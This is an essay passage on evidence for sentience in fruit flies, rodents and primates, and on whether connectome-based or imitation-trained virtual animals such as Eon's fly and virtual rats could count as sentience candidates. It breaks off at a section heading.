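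Grover, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differential mechanisms underlie trace and delay conditioning in Drosophila*, tested whether flies can connect two events separated by a gap in time. They tethered each fly inside a small virtual-reality arena, where it could beat its wings and try to turn. The fly saw an upright T and an upside-down T, and an infrared laser heated it after one of them. The flies later steered away from that shape, even when the gap between the picture and the heat had been as long as about 20 seconds. Half-second puffs of air during training spoiled this learning, but even stronger puffs had no effect on flies for which the picture and the heat overlapped.

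The flies therefore seem to need something like attention to bridge the gap. The team traced this to a set of ring-shaped neurons in the central complex. With repeated training, these neurons stayed active longer after the picture disappeared, and the puffs cut that activity short. Silencing them abolished the learning, but silencing the main output of the mushroom bodies did not. The result fits well with Klein and Barron's view of the central complex, and it shows one component of the unlimited associative learning that Ginsburg and Jablonka look for.

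Learning across a gap is weaker evidence of consciousness than it may seem. The idea that it requires awareness comes largely from experiments on people, but *Fishnition* cites findings that people can learn this way from cues they are not aware of, and that even patients in a vegetative state can do it.

Fruit flies also become more sensitive after an injury. In *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*, Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019) put flies on a heated plate. At 42 °C a fly tried to escape about three times a minute, but at 38 °C it hardly tried. The researchers then amputated the right middle leg of each fly, and five days later the flies were trying to escape at 38 °C too. The effect peaked after a week and lasted more than three weeks. In people, a similar condition called allodynia makes mild warmth or a light touch painful.

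The team also found that the flies became sensitive because signals from the damaged nerve had killed about 40% of the inhibitory neurons in one part of the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. Flies in which the researchers prevented these deaths did not become sensitive. The team found no such loss in the brain. The escape requires the brain, but the lasting change seems to be in the signals on their way there. We can infer little from this about whether those signals hurt when they arrive. Two papers from 2026 suggest that the effect is real and not limited to one laboratory. *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain* reports it again in fruit flies, and *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia* reports something similar in ants four days after amputation.

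Sleep is another possible sign of sentience, because in people it separates conscious states from unconscious ones. Flies alternate between quiet sleep, in which brain activity drops, and active sleep, in which the brain is nearly as active as when the fly is awake but the fly responds less to its surroundings. *Multivariate classification of multichannel long-term electrophysiology data identifies different sleep stages* found that flies extend the proboscis, their feeding tube, both asleep and awake. The movements look identical, but the accompanying brain activity differs. These findings don't show that flies dream. *Experimentally induced active and quiet sleep engage non-overlapping transcriptional programs in Drosophila* describes any evolutionary link between active sleep in flies and REM sleep, in which most human dreams occur, as speculative. *Current Evidence for Sleep States in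 Drosophila* includes storing memories and clearing waste from the brain among the possible uses of fly sleep, and neither obviously requires experience.

Chittka and colleagues warn against reading emotions into such behaviour. After shocks or shaking that they cannot escape, many animals, including fruit flies, stop trying to get away even when they could. Headless cockroaches do this too, so behaviour that looks like despair may not be evidence of it.

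Matilda Gibbons, who led the bumblebee study, was also the lead author of the 2022 review that applied Birch's eight criteria to insects. In that review, adult flies met six: harm receptors, brain regions that combine senses, pathways between the two, altered responses under painkillers, motivational trade-offs, and learning about harm. The missing two are flexible protection of injuries and valuing painkillers. Flies groom themselves when dusty, but dust isn't an injury, and Rethink Priorities points out that the grooming is highly stereotyped.

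### Adult flies and maggots

Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates but their larvae only as investigation priorities. Fruit fly larvae do have heat-sensitive harm receptors all over their bodies, some of which use the same molecules as the adult's, and they can learn to avoid an odour that came with punishment. But unlike an adult's, a larva's central complex has not fully developed. This structure does the most to make a fly's brain comparable to a midbrain, so Klein and Barron's argument is much weaker for larvae.

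A larva could still be sentient, perhaps because some other part of its brain performs a similar function, so it is an investigation priority. Macri and Giurfa, who study honeybees, argue in a commentary on Birch's book that this kind of uncertainty should prompt new experiments. They suggest studying emotional states, brain structure and learning across a time gap.

An exact emulation of an adult fly could therefore be a sentience candidate, while an equally exact emulation of a maggot could be at most an investigation priority.

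### The virtual flies of 2025 and 2026

A virtual fly can move convincingly without a copy of a fly's brain. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a physics simulation of a fruit fly's whole body, controlled by artificial neural networks trained only to move it as real flies move. The simulated fly walked and flew realistically in response to steering signals.

The start-up Eon Systems attempted something closer to an emulation. In its video, a virtual fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean off dust, continues to the food and eats. According to *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the brain is an existing model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, built from the connectome of an adult fly, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Its simulated neurons are nearly as simple as those that drove the Lego robot. The body, from another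 laboratory, has 87 joints.

The program passes information between the virtual brain and body every 15 milliseconds. Sugar on the virtual leg, for example, activates the brain's sugar-sensing neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The program then reads the activity of a few neurons that would normally carry commands to the body. Two of them steer, one sets the walking speed and another triggers feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

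The comparison is fair, but much of the fly is missing. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's fly uses only a few commands, and Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each should affect the movement. Its visual system runs, but they call it "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little influence on what the fly does. The realistic walking is poor evidence of a realistic brain, since *The digital sphinx* got a virtual fly to walk with a worm's connectome. Most importantly for sentience, Eon says that learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

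Publicity for the fly was less careful. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported Eon's claim of a complete emulation with more than 125,000 neurons. At that point Eon had released code for the brain model, which Shiu's team had already published, but not for the new part, the connection to the body. The neuron count measures how much of the wiring diagram the program contains. An embodied Turing test would measure how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matches a living fly's, and Eon's account gives no figure for that.

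On 3 September 2026, Google Research and its partners, including the Janelia research campus in Virginia, released a connectome of the male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons. Earlier maps of the adult brain had left out the nerve cord. Because the new map includes both, a simulated brain could in principle control a virtual body through the fly's own wiring.

Within weeks, people online had connected the map to the video games Beat Saber, Doom, Minecraft and Super Mario 64. One program put a fly on the user's desktop, and someone made a fly trade cryptocurrency.

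Mineault, who writes about NeuroAI, looked at the code behind these demonstrations where he could find it and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. The Beat Saber fly's author said that it could play only the one track it had learned, so it was barely using what it saw. Other projects put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's own connections until it played well. Mineault says the fly's wiring is irrelevant in those cases.

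### Which of the fly's markers the copies show

Eon's fly is a better test case than the games because its builders have described in detail what it can and can't do. The table compares it with a living fly on the eight criteria.

| Criterion | Living adult fly | Eon's virtual fly |
|---|---|---|
| Harm receptors | Yes | Bitter-taste neurons, but no input for heat or injury |
| Brain regions that combine senses | Yes | Wiring copied, with simplified neurons |
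| Pathways from the receptors to those regions | Yes | Wiring in the brain copied, but no nerve cord |
| Painkillers change the response to harm | Yes | None shown |
| Motivational trade-offs | Yes | None shown, and hunger largely missing |
| Flexible protection of injuries | Not credited | None shown |
| Learning about harm | Yes | None shown, and learning largely missing |
| Valuing painkillers | Not credited | None shown |

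Copying a connectome copies the brain's structure, so the virtual fly does best on the structural criteria. These are also the criteria that an unconscious person meets. The virtual fly does not fully meet them, because the harm receptors in a fly's legs send their signals to the nerve cord, which Eon's model lacks. The male connectome could supply the missing nerve cord.

In Eon's video, the virtual fly interrupts its walk to the banana to clean itself because dust activates a circuit that triggers grooming. Although this looks like a trade-off, there is no sign that the fly compares being dirty with being hungry. A better test would be to make the food scarcer or the obstacle harmful and see whether a hungry fly behaved differently from a full one, but that would require a working model of hunger.

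Learning from harm is the most important gap. A living fly can remember one bad encounter with an odour for a day. Eon's program could activate the virtual fly's bitter-taste neurons repeatedly, but with learning largely missing, the fly would have little ability to learn to avoid the place where it happened. The connectome alone can't supply this ability, because it records which neurons were connected in one fly at one time, but not the rules by which experience strengthens or weakens those connections.

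Some of the game-playing flies change with practice. Their programmers choose a score, and an algorithm adjusts the network to raise it. This is a kind of learning, but losing points in Beat Saber doesn't injure the fly, and the algorithm works differently from a fly's brain. In Grover and colleagues' experiment on real flies, particular dopamine neurons responded to the heat and affected particular neurons in the central complex. When the researchers activated those dopamine neurons with light instead of heat, the flies still learned to avoid the picture.

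This suggests a good test for a future copy. Its builders could add what biologists know about dopamine and changing connections, then show the virtual fly a picture and heat it some seconds later. If the fly learned to avoid the picture, and a puff of air during the gap disrupted the learning, it would reproduce a detailed pattern found in living flies. The result would be much less impressive if someone had adjusted the model to produce it.

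The evidence for the other markers is no stronger. Eon does not report that its fly sleeps or grows more sensitive after losing a leg. The fly also does not meet Klein and Barron's standard, which requires a model of the body in space shaped by the animal's current needs. It has the wiring of the central complex but lacks most of those needs. Klein and Barron wrote in 2016 that, as far as they knew, no existing machine met their standard, and Eon's description of its fly gives no reason to think that it does.

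### Are people right to feel uneasy?

Mineault states flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious and that nobody has uploaded a fly. His technical points support the second claim better than the first. They show that the demonstrations fail to reproduce a fly, but a program could in theory be a bad copy and still feel something. Still, the only reason to suspect that these programs feel anything is that they are based on a fly. That reason is much weaker if they don't behave like a fly and the connectome is sometimes irrelevant to what they do.

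He also explains how crude the underlying brain model is. Shiu's team gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by a single number, which they had found by trial and error. Such a model can predict feeding and grooming, which is remarkable, but it seems unlikely to preserve whatever makes a fly feel unless feeling depends only on the broad pattern of connections.

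In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, the blogger Matt Webb (2026) agrees that the connectome is unlikely to be sentient but is still queasy about the games. He thinks that sentience comes in degrees, and that the pattern of a fly's neurons captures something essential about the fly. He also speculates that future sentient machines might descend from a small brain like this one. The lack of respect bothers him. If people treat a fly's connectome as a toy, he asks, what will they do with a cat's, or a human baby's? He doesn't want the experiments to stop, and he points out that scientists have bred and killed countless living fruit flies, sometimes for frivolous reasons.

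Webb's unease is about people's habits, so it applies whether or not today's virtual flies feel anything, and it isn't evidence that they do. But it raises a practical problem with waiting for better copies, because improvements will probably come gradually. Somebody may add hunger one year and learning the next, and by the time a virtual fly has most of the markers, thousands of people may be used to tormenting it for fun.

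### What a complete match would change

Suppose somebody built a full emulation of an adult fly, including the nerve cord, hunger and connections that change with experience. Suppose also that it avoided an odour after a single shock, endured further shocks for something it had learned to want, and tried to escape from a merely warm surface a week after losing a leg. Birch's argument would then make it a sentience candidate, because the living fly is one. For anyone who accepts both his argument and his view of flies, the fly would be the stage at which artificial animals become sentience candidates.

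People who think that feeling requires a cortex would not be persuaded that the emulation feels anything, because they think the fly it copies feels nothing. Klein and Barron would find the possibility harder to dismiss. They describe the capacity for experience in terms of what a brain does, but they insist on tying this to the problems real animals face as they move around. An emulation that had to find food and avoid damage in a virtual world would face something like those problems.

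The same behavior would be much weaker evidence of sentience in an artificial fly trained by imitation, particularly if its training included films of flies escaping from hot plates.

Khuong and colleagues found that blocking the output of one type of sensory neuron stopped adult flies from trying to escape the heat and prevented the lasting sensitivity after amputation. As a possible precaution, the builders of a fly emulation could block the output of its copies of those neurons before running an experiment that might hurt it.

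## The artificial mouse

The mouse is the first animal in the series whose sentience few scientists seriously doubt. It has the same kinds of harm receptors as a person, its brain has most of the same major regions, and many of the same drugs ease its pain, which is why companies test new painkillers on mice and rats before people. The artificial versions are much further behind. Virtual rats can walk, groom and gallop convincingly, and a supercomputer has simulated a whole mouse cortex, but neither simulation includes anything that works like an injury.

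### Experiments on pain and pleasure in rodents

A mouse may jerk its paw away from a pin by reflex, so pain researchers look for tests that an animal could not pass by reflex alone. Many of these tests rely on the animal's memory of a place. In *Ketamine reduces aversion in rodent pain models*, researchers let eight rats explore two connected chambers for ten minutes. Then, for another ten minutes, they repeatedly pricked a hind paw in one chamber but not in the other. When the rats could again move freely, without any pricking, they spent less time in the chamber where they had been pricked. If the pricking had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur only about one time in 40.

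Place tests can also reveal differences that reflexes don't show. *Chronic pain induces generalized enhancement of aversion* describes experiments in which researchers heated rats' hind paws with a laser at a weak or a strong painful setting. The rats pulled away every time at both settings, so counting withdrawals could not show how much worse the strong one was. The researchers instead measured how much the rats avoided the chamber where they had felt each one. They found that lasting pain in one part of the body can make a rat more averse to harm elsewhere.

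Relief from pain can make a place attractive. In 2009 Tamara King and colleagues tied off spinal nerves in rats, then gave them the drug clonidine in one of two chambers. The injured rats came to prefer that chamber, but rats given a sham operation did not. The drug apparently had no appeal of its own, so the injured rats must have been getting relief from something unpleasant that persisted even when nobody touched them.

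Opioids complicate this test because healthy animals like them too. *In vivo and in vitro Characterization of a Partial Mu Opioid Receptor* reports that uninjured mice preferred a chamber where they had received 3 milligrams of oxycodone per kilogram of body weight, but 1 milligram had no such effect. The lower dose also left inflamed paws as sensitive as before. Yet doses too low to change the paws' sensitivity stopped mice from avoiding a chamber that they associated with the inflammation. Similarly, people on morphine sometimes say that they still feel the pain but it bothers them less. The mouse result is some of the best evidence that a mouse's pain involves more than a reflex, because the drug seemed to make the experience less bad without changing the reflex.

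Other researchers study mice's faces. A mouse in pain tightens its eyes, its nose and cheeks bulge, and its ears and whiskers change position. *A New Tool for Quantifying Mouse Facial Expressions* (Le Moëne and Larsson, 2023) tracked seven facial features in freely moving mice. The mice opened their eyes wider when they tasted something pleasant or felt a harmless touch, and narrowed them when they tasted something bitter or felt pain. *Cracking the Valence Code* describes an AI system that sorts mouse expressions by how positive or negative they are and how aroused the mouse is. It checks the results with drugs that alter mood, and links the expressions to activity in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain involved in reward.

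A face could still change by reflex, as Irvine warned about the rat's grimace. The strongest reply is Nejc Dolensek and colleagues' finding that a mouse's expression depends on both the taste and what that taste is currently worth to the mouse, which changes with thirst, for example. *Beyond the three-chamber test* calls this work highly compelling. Expressions are still weaker evidence than the place tests, because a simple circuit could adjust a reflex according to thirst, much as hunger adjusts the worm's response to danger. It is much harder for such a circuit to explain why an injured rat returns to the room where it once found relief.

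### Does feeling depend on the cortex or the midbrain?

Scientists who agree that mice suffer still disagree about which parts of the brain make this possible. Most neuroscientists would say the cortex. People with damage to the main visual area of the cortex can sometimes point to objects they insist they can't see, a condition called blindsight. Their midbrain still receives signals from their eyes, so it can apparently guide behaviour without producing any visual experience. The cortex also affects how unpleasant pain is. After surgeons cut into the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, to treat severe pain, some patients said they still felt the pain but no longer minded it much. The ketamine study found that the drug reduced aversion in rats by calming an overactive anterior cingulate cortex.

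Jaak Panksepp, who founded the field of affective neuroscience, thought that the basic emotions arise below the cortex. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still eat, explore and play-fight. Electrical stimulation of certain sites in and near the midbrain makes animals flee or attack, and they learn to avoid some kinds of stimulation and seek out others. When surgeons stimulated similar sites in people, some patients reported sudden terror. Those who think feeling requires a cortex can reply that the stimulation would also have affected the patients' cortex.

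Children born without most of their cortex provide a more direct test. In hydranencephaly, a stroke or infection before birth destroys most of the upper brain, and fluid fills the space. Merker spent a week with five of these children and their families. His 2007 paper reports that the children smiled and laughed at things they liked, and fussed, arched their backs or cried at things they didn't. In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues described four children with little or no cortex who could tell familiar people from strangers and had favourite pieces of music. Doctors had often assumed that such children were in a vegetative state.

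Critics point out that some cortex usually survives. Merker replied that the surviving pieces are often in the visual area, yet the children tend to hear better than they see, so the remnants do not seem to explain what they can do. A harder objection to answer is that none of the children could describe an experience, and they might cry and smile without having one. A brain that develops without a cortex may also organise itself differently, in which case what the midbrain does in these children is not what it does in everyone else.

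The evidence shows that emotional behaviour does not need a cortex, but not whether those who lack one feel the emotion. The evidence that feeling needs a cortex is also incomplete. Blindsight suggests that adults need part of the cortex to see consciously, but not that they need it to feel pain. At least one man still found pain distressing after losing most of his anterior cingulate cortex, along with other regions that researchers associate with the unpleasantness of pain. A careful person could reasonably think that feeling needs a cortex or that it does not.

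The dispute over whether sentience requires a cortex or only a midbrain doesn't affect the case for mice, which have both. Only a theory that requires something found in primates but not in mice could exclude them. The dispute does matter for fish, which have a midbrain but no neocortex.

### The fish between the fly and the mouse

The plan by Zador and colleagues places fish between flies and rodents. Brian Key, one of the three researchers who traced the worm's trade-off circuit, argued in 2016 that fish do not feel pain. In his view, human pain depends on the layered, densely interconnected structure of the cortex, and fish have no brain structure that could perform the same function. Lynne Sneddon and others cite behaviour as evidence that fish do feel pain. Trout that she injected in the lips with acid or bee venom rocked from side to side and took much longer to start feeding again,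 and morphine reduced such reactions. Zebrafish normally preferred a tank compartment with plants and gravel to a bare one, but after an injection of acid they moved to the bare one if its water contained a painkiller. This closely resembles the evidence from injured rats, so anyone who accepts it in rats but not in fish is relying on differences in anatomy. Key's critics add that his argument would seem to exclude birds, which lack a layered cortex like a mammal's but can do many of the things mammals do.

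This dispute would also apply to an exact emulation of an adult zebrafish. Birch, who counts all adult vertebrates as sentience candidates, would include it, while Key would say it feels nothing. Most work on emulating zebrafish uses larvae, whose transparent heads let researchers watch almost all of their roughly 100,000 neurons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* notes that these recordings usually take place five or six days after fertilisation, when the fish have only limited memory and behaviour. Microscopes that cover nearly the whole brain take only one to four images a second, too few to catch individual signals. The virtual zebrafish listed in *The embodied brain* swim, flee and respond to what they see, but none models pain. A copy of a week-old larva would therefore have a weaker claim to sentience than a copy of an adult, even for someone confident that adult fish suffer.

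### The virtual rat

The best-known artificial rodents are rats, although a virtual mouse with muscles also exists. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) based a virtual body on measurements of laboratory rats. It had 38 independently controllable movements, a low-resolution camera on its head, touch sensors in its paws, and senses of balance and limb position. They trained an artificial neural network by trial and error, with rewards for success, to control the body in four tasks: jumping over gaps, collecting blue orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and tapping a ball twice, 0.8 seconds apart. The network had to identify the task from the camera images.

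The virtual rat learned to run, rear, climb and spin. It galloped with a similar number of strides per second to a real rat, but its movements did not exactly match a real rat's. This mismatch is unsurprising, because the training rewarded it for completing the tasks and not for moving like a rat.

The next version learned by imitation. Harvard Gazette's *Want to make robots more agile?* (2024) explains that the researchers recorded real rats moving freely, gave a network the path a rat's body had followed, and trained it to produce the forces needed to follow the same path. Your brain solves a similar problem when you reach for a cup of coffee. The virtual rat could also imitate movements that were not in its training data.

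In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024, corrected in 2025), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues then compared the network with recordings from the brains of rats making the same movements. They report that the network's activity predicted the rats' brain activity better than any feature of the rats' movements did. They corrected the paper because a software bug had led them to discard many usable neurons, but their conclusions did not change. The main comparison now covers 1,788 neurons in the dorsolateral striatum, which helps to control practised movements, and 1,095 in the motor cortex.

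This is the most impressive match between an artificial animal and a mammal's brain in the series so far, because the researchers had trained the network to match the rats' movements, not their neural activity. But Aldarondo and colleagues used a weaker test than Feather and colleagues ask for. They tested whether the network predicted brain activity better than the movements alone did, whereas Feather and colleagues would require the network to be as close to a rat's brain as another rat's brain is. More importantly for sentience, both regions are mainly of interest for controlling movement. The researchers did not compare the network with the regions that make a rat avoid a place where someone pricked its paw, and had no reason to, because nothing in the network's training could hurt it.

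*MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made the method faster and more widely available. Its virtual rat typically keeps each tracked point on its body within about a centimetre of where it should be, which is less than 5% of a rat's length. In about 40% of attempts, it can follow a real rat's movements for two minutes without going badly off course. Most of the improvement came from the first few minutes of recordings. Zhang and colleagues also used the method on a virtual fruit fly, stick insect, worm and mouse foreleg. If moving like an animal were good evidence of having feelings like one, the evidence for the virtual worm would be almost as strong as for the virtual rat.

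The newest virtual rat, described in *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026), can do more than imitate recorded movements. Its builders trained it on an hour of recordings of rats walking, rearing, sitting still and grooming. One part of the system continues the current movement, another suggests new ones, and the rat learns when to switch between them. This lets it explore an arena and follow a scent to treats. It finds them even when they are all far away, while versions without the part that suggests new movements fail. When rewarded for moving faster, it began to trot and gallop much as living rats do, although the recordings contained neither gait.

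The gallop is a genuine success by Leonard Dung's standard, but it is evidence about how rats move. The training included hardly any of the behaviour that persuades people that rats feel pain. The virtual rat has touch sensors in its paws, but nothing marks a touch as harmful. It doesn't get hungry, so it looks for treats in the same way whether it has found none or ten. Nobody injured it, gave it anything like a painkiller, or made it choose between a treat and a shock. It grooms only because the filmed rats did, so an observer who sees it lick its side should not conclude that its side hurts.

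The virtual rat does not sense the reward that treats bring, which bears on whether missing a treat could feel bad to it. The reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the network. The rat senses the position of its body, the forces on it, touch on its paws and the direction of the scent. Its builders describe it as effectively "blind and deaf". Motors at its joints serve as its muscles.

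### Models of the mouse's brain

Other researchers model the mouse's brain without a body. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice, mostly while the mice watched videos of natural scenes. They trained the shared core of an artificial network on more than 15 hours of recordings from eight of the mice, then adapted it to other mice. With less than half an hour of recordings from a new mouse, the model's predictions reached a correlation of 0.65 with the activity of a typical neuron, on a scale where 1 is the best score possible given the neurons' random variation. Models trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to do as well. The model also predicted responses to moving dots and other patterns unlike anything in its training data.

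These predictions can be accurate even if the network works differently from the brain. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) looked inside the same model, found that it processes images differently from a mouse, and called it a "partial digital twin". Even a perfect version would reproduce only what a mouse's visual cortex does when the mouse sees something, and would have no way to dislike what it saw.

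One of the most detailed simulations of an animal's brain takes the opposite approach and starts from the neurons. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners announced a model of the entire mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion connections and 86 regions. The simulation divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that it runs 32 times slower than a living brain, which is fast for a model this detailed. He also said that it lacks plasticity, so its connections can't change with experience. It has no neuromodulators, the chemicals such as dopamine that adjust the activity of whole regions, and it simulates the senses only roughly.

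The team built the simulation from databases of cell types and of connections between regions, rather than copying a particular mouse, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain synapse by synapse. The largest map of mouse wiring mentioned in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) covers one cubic millimetre of cortex. Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes another team's simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, but a program with the right number of neurons can still connect them incorrectly.

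Merker and Panksepp think a simulated cortex leaves out the part of the brain that produces feelings. Someone who thinks feeling depends on the right computations in a cortex has more reason to take the simulation seriously, but still has good reasons for doubt. In a living mouse, the brainstem keeps the cortex awake, largely through neuromodulators, and people with severe brainstem damage can fall into a coma even if their cortex is intact. The model has neither a brainstem nor neuromodulators. It also receives no signals from an injured body, so even if it had experiences, there would be no particular reason to expect pain.

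### What an artificial mouse would have to do

Scientists disagree about whether flies feel anything, but they have mapped a fly's whole nervous system and can run a crude simulation of its brain. Hardly anyone doubts that mice feel pain, but each artificial rodent reproduces only a small part of a real one. The virtual rats copy a rat's movements but not its brain, and the simulated cortex has about a seventh of a mouse brain's neurons and no body.

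The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* illustrates what imitation leaves out with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentioned, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would have the memory. Similarly, a network trained on films of healthy rats contains no information about how an injured rat behaves.

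Birch's condition would apply once a complete emulation of a mouse's nervous system behaved in the ways that make a living mouse a sentience candidate. Walking and grooming would not be enough. The experiments on living rodents suggest what to look for:

- After damage to one virtual paw, the emulation guards or licks that paw, and stops when its operators block the signals from it.
- It later avoids the chamber where the damage happened, even when nothing there can hurt it any more.
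- It comes to prefer a chamber where it received a simulated painkiller, but only if it is injured.
- It puts up with some harm to get food, puts up with more when it is hungry, and makes the choice from memory before it reaches either.

An emulation that did all of this would match a living mouse on the four behavioural criteria, and its copied wiring would satisfy most of the other criteria. Since it would include both the cortex and the midbrain, neither side of that dispute could dismiss it for lacking the right part of the brain. To deny that it was sentient, they would have to argue that software cannot feel or that the copy omitted an important detail.

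The same case would be much harder to make for an imitation-trained mouse, as the painkiller test shows. An emulation that included the relevant chemistry would have simulated opioid receptors, so researchers could add simulated morphine and see what happened. An imitation-trained network has no receptors, so its builders would have to invent something to represent the drug and decide how it affected the network. Those choices could largely determine the result in advance.

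Mineault and colleagues propose a version of the embodied Turing test that could include such behaviour. It would test whether a virtual animal behaves as its species typically does, which they compare to predicting the climate. Predicting an animal's exact movements is more like forecasting the weather, which soon becomes impossible. The judges could be people, or programs built from the reactions of people or of other members of the species. The researchers would test the virtual animal in a range of environments, including some it had not been trained in, and check whether it could learn. They warn that builders might learn to satisfy an automated judge without improving the animal. If the unfamiliar situations included an injury, passing would be some evidence of sentience as well as of realistic behaviour.

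The next mouse models will probably fall between today's partial models and a full emulation. Fellous and colleagues think that a "coarse-grained" twin of the whole mouse brain, running on chips that imitate neurons, is feasible within five years. Birch's argument would not automatically apply to it, because a coarse model simplifies the wiring that an emulation copies. The case for its sentience would therefore depend heavily on how it behaved when hurt. But if Merker is right, the first artificial rodent that deserves concern might be much smaller. A faithful model of the midbrain and nearby structures, connected to a body that could be hungry or injured, might have what sentience requires long before anyone had simulated the rest of the brain.

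## The artificial primate

Nearly every scientific rule for deciding which animals may be sentient sets the threshold at the mouse or lower. The exceptions are a few theories on which feeling requires something only primates have. If one of them is right, a mouse might limp, hide and seek out painkillers while feeling nothing, and the monkey would be the first animal in the series that could suffer. Some of the best experiments on seeing without awareness have also involved monkeys, and their results suggest what to look for in an artificial animal.

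### Theories on which only primates feel

*Higher-order theories* hold that a mental state is conscious only if the brain also represents itself as being in that state. Suppose a mouse injures its paw. Its brain may register the damage, make the mouse limp and store a memory of where the injury happened. On a higher-order theory, the mouse feels no pain unless some further process in its brain represents it as being in pain.

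Edmund Rolls's version is one of the most demanding. When a plan with several steps fails, the planner has to work out which step was at fault. Rolls argues that this requires thoughts about one's own earlier thoughts, arranged by something like grammar, and he thinks that a creature with such thoughts is conscious. The thoughts need not be in a spoken language, so his theory does not rule out monkeys.

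The anatomical part of the argument concerns the granular prefrontal cortex, named after a thick layer of small, grain-like neurons. Primates have it and rodents do not. If people need this region to represent their own mental states, and nothing else can perform that function, mice can't feel pain. The weak step is the assumption that nothing else can. Stanislas Dehaene and Hakwan Lau, who defend two other theories of consciousness, also give prefrontal areas a large role in human experience. But Birch notes that both allow for simpler versions, built differently, in other animals.

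*What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?*, a forum post, gives a reason to take the primate-only view seriously. Rats that have lost their cortex still do much of what other rats do. If that behaviour is a sign of feeling, feeling doesn't need a cortex, and animals only distantly related to mammals may have it too. If feeling does need a cortex, much of what rats do is not a sign of it. The post concludes that the middle position, on which most mammals are conscious and hardly any other animals are, becomes somewhat less likely. This is a fair point about eating and playing, but it has less force against the experiments on relief from lasting pain, unless rats without a cortex can pass those too.

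Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for his work on fear in rats, has sometimes seemed sympathetic to the primate-only view, but his current position is more generous. LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness*, distinguishes three kinds of consciousness, which he takes from the psychologist Endel Tulving:

| Kind | What it involves | Brain area LeDoux links to it | Who might have it |
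|---|---|---|---|
| Anoetic | An unspoken sense of oneself and the world in the moment | Medial cortex, including medial prefrontal areas | All mammals |
| Noetic | Explicit awareness of things and facts | Lateral prefrontal cortex | Primates |
| Autonoetic | Awareness of oneself as existing over time | Lateral frontal pole | Humans, and perhaps other great apes |

Birch considers the anoetic kind by far the closest to sentience, since feeling pain doesn't require knowledge of facts or of one's own past. On this reading, LeDoux's scheme leaves the threshold for animal sentience at the mouse.

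LeDoux is much more sceptical about the evidence. A rat in danger freezes and its heart rate rises, but he argues that the feeling of fear comes from separate circuits that run in parallel with the ones behind these reactions, so freezing does not show that rats feel something like fear, even if they do. He calls his own scheme highly speculative, and still favours caution in ethical decisions.

His theory also faces a difficulty common to higher-order views. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of LeDoux's book of that name, raises the question of what consciousness adds if it only means representing one's own mental states again, since the brain might do that unconsciously.

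### Prefrontal damage and uncertain rats

If feeling depended on the prefrontal cortex, people who lost it would stop feeling. In the 1930s the neurologist Richard Brickner described a stockbroker whose surgeon had removed large parts of both frontal lobes along with a tumour. The man became boastful, childish and easily distracted, but he could hold a conversation, and nobody thought he was unconscious. Defenders of prefrontal theories reply that some of his prefrontal cortex survived.

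Smaller injuries provide more precise evidence. In 2014 Stephen Fleming and colleagues tested people with damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex. These patients judged what they saw as well as other people did, but they were worse at telling when they had judged correctly. This suggests that the region contributes more to assessing perceptions than to having them. A higher-order theorist could answer that having a perception and assessing it are not easy to separate.

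Babies are another problem for the view that sentience requires a well-developed granular prefrontal cortex, because their prefrontal cortex is immature and few people believe that they feel nothing. Birch leaves any view with this requirement out of his range of realistic positions.

Rats seem able to track how sure they are. In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal played rats bursts of noise and rewarded them for classifying each one as short or long. A rat could also decline the test and take a smaller, guaranteed reward. Rats declined more often when the noise was close to the borderline between short and long. Critics answered that the rats might simply have learned that choices about noises of intermediate length are rewarded less often, which requires no knowledge of their own minds.

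A later experiment is harder to explain in this way. In 2014 Armin Lak, Adam Kepecs and colleagues had rats classify mixtures of odours and then wait an unpredictable time for a reward. The rats waited longer when they were more likely to be right. The researchers then inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, which in rats has no granular layer. The rats classified odours as accurately as before, but how long they waited no longer reflected how likely they were to be right.

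A rat can therefore monitor something like its own confidence without the tissue that the primate argument relies on. This ability falls well short of the grammatical thoughts that Rolls requires, but other higher-order theories require less. Lau's theory requires the brain to sort reliable signals from noise, which is much closer to what the rats were doing. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports signs of metacognition (monitoring one's own mental processes) in a growing range of species, but warns that none of the studies proves that consciousness is involved.

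### Whether there is always a fact to find

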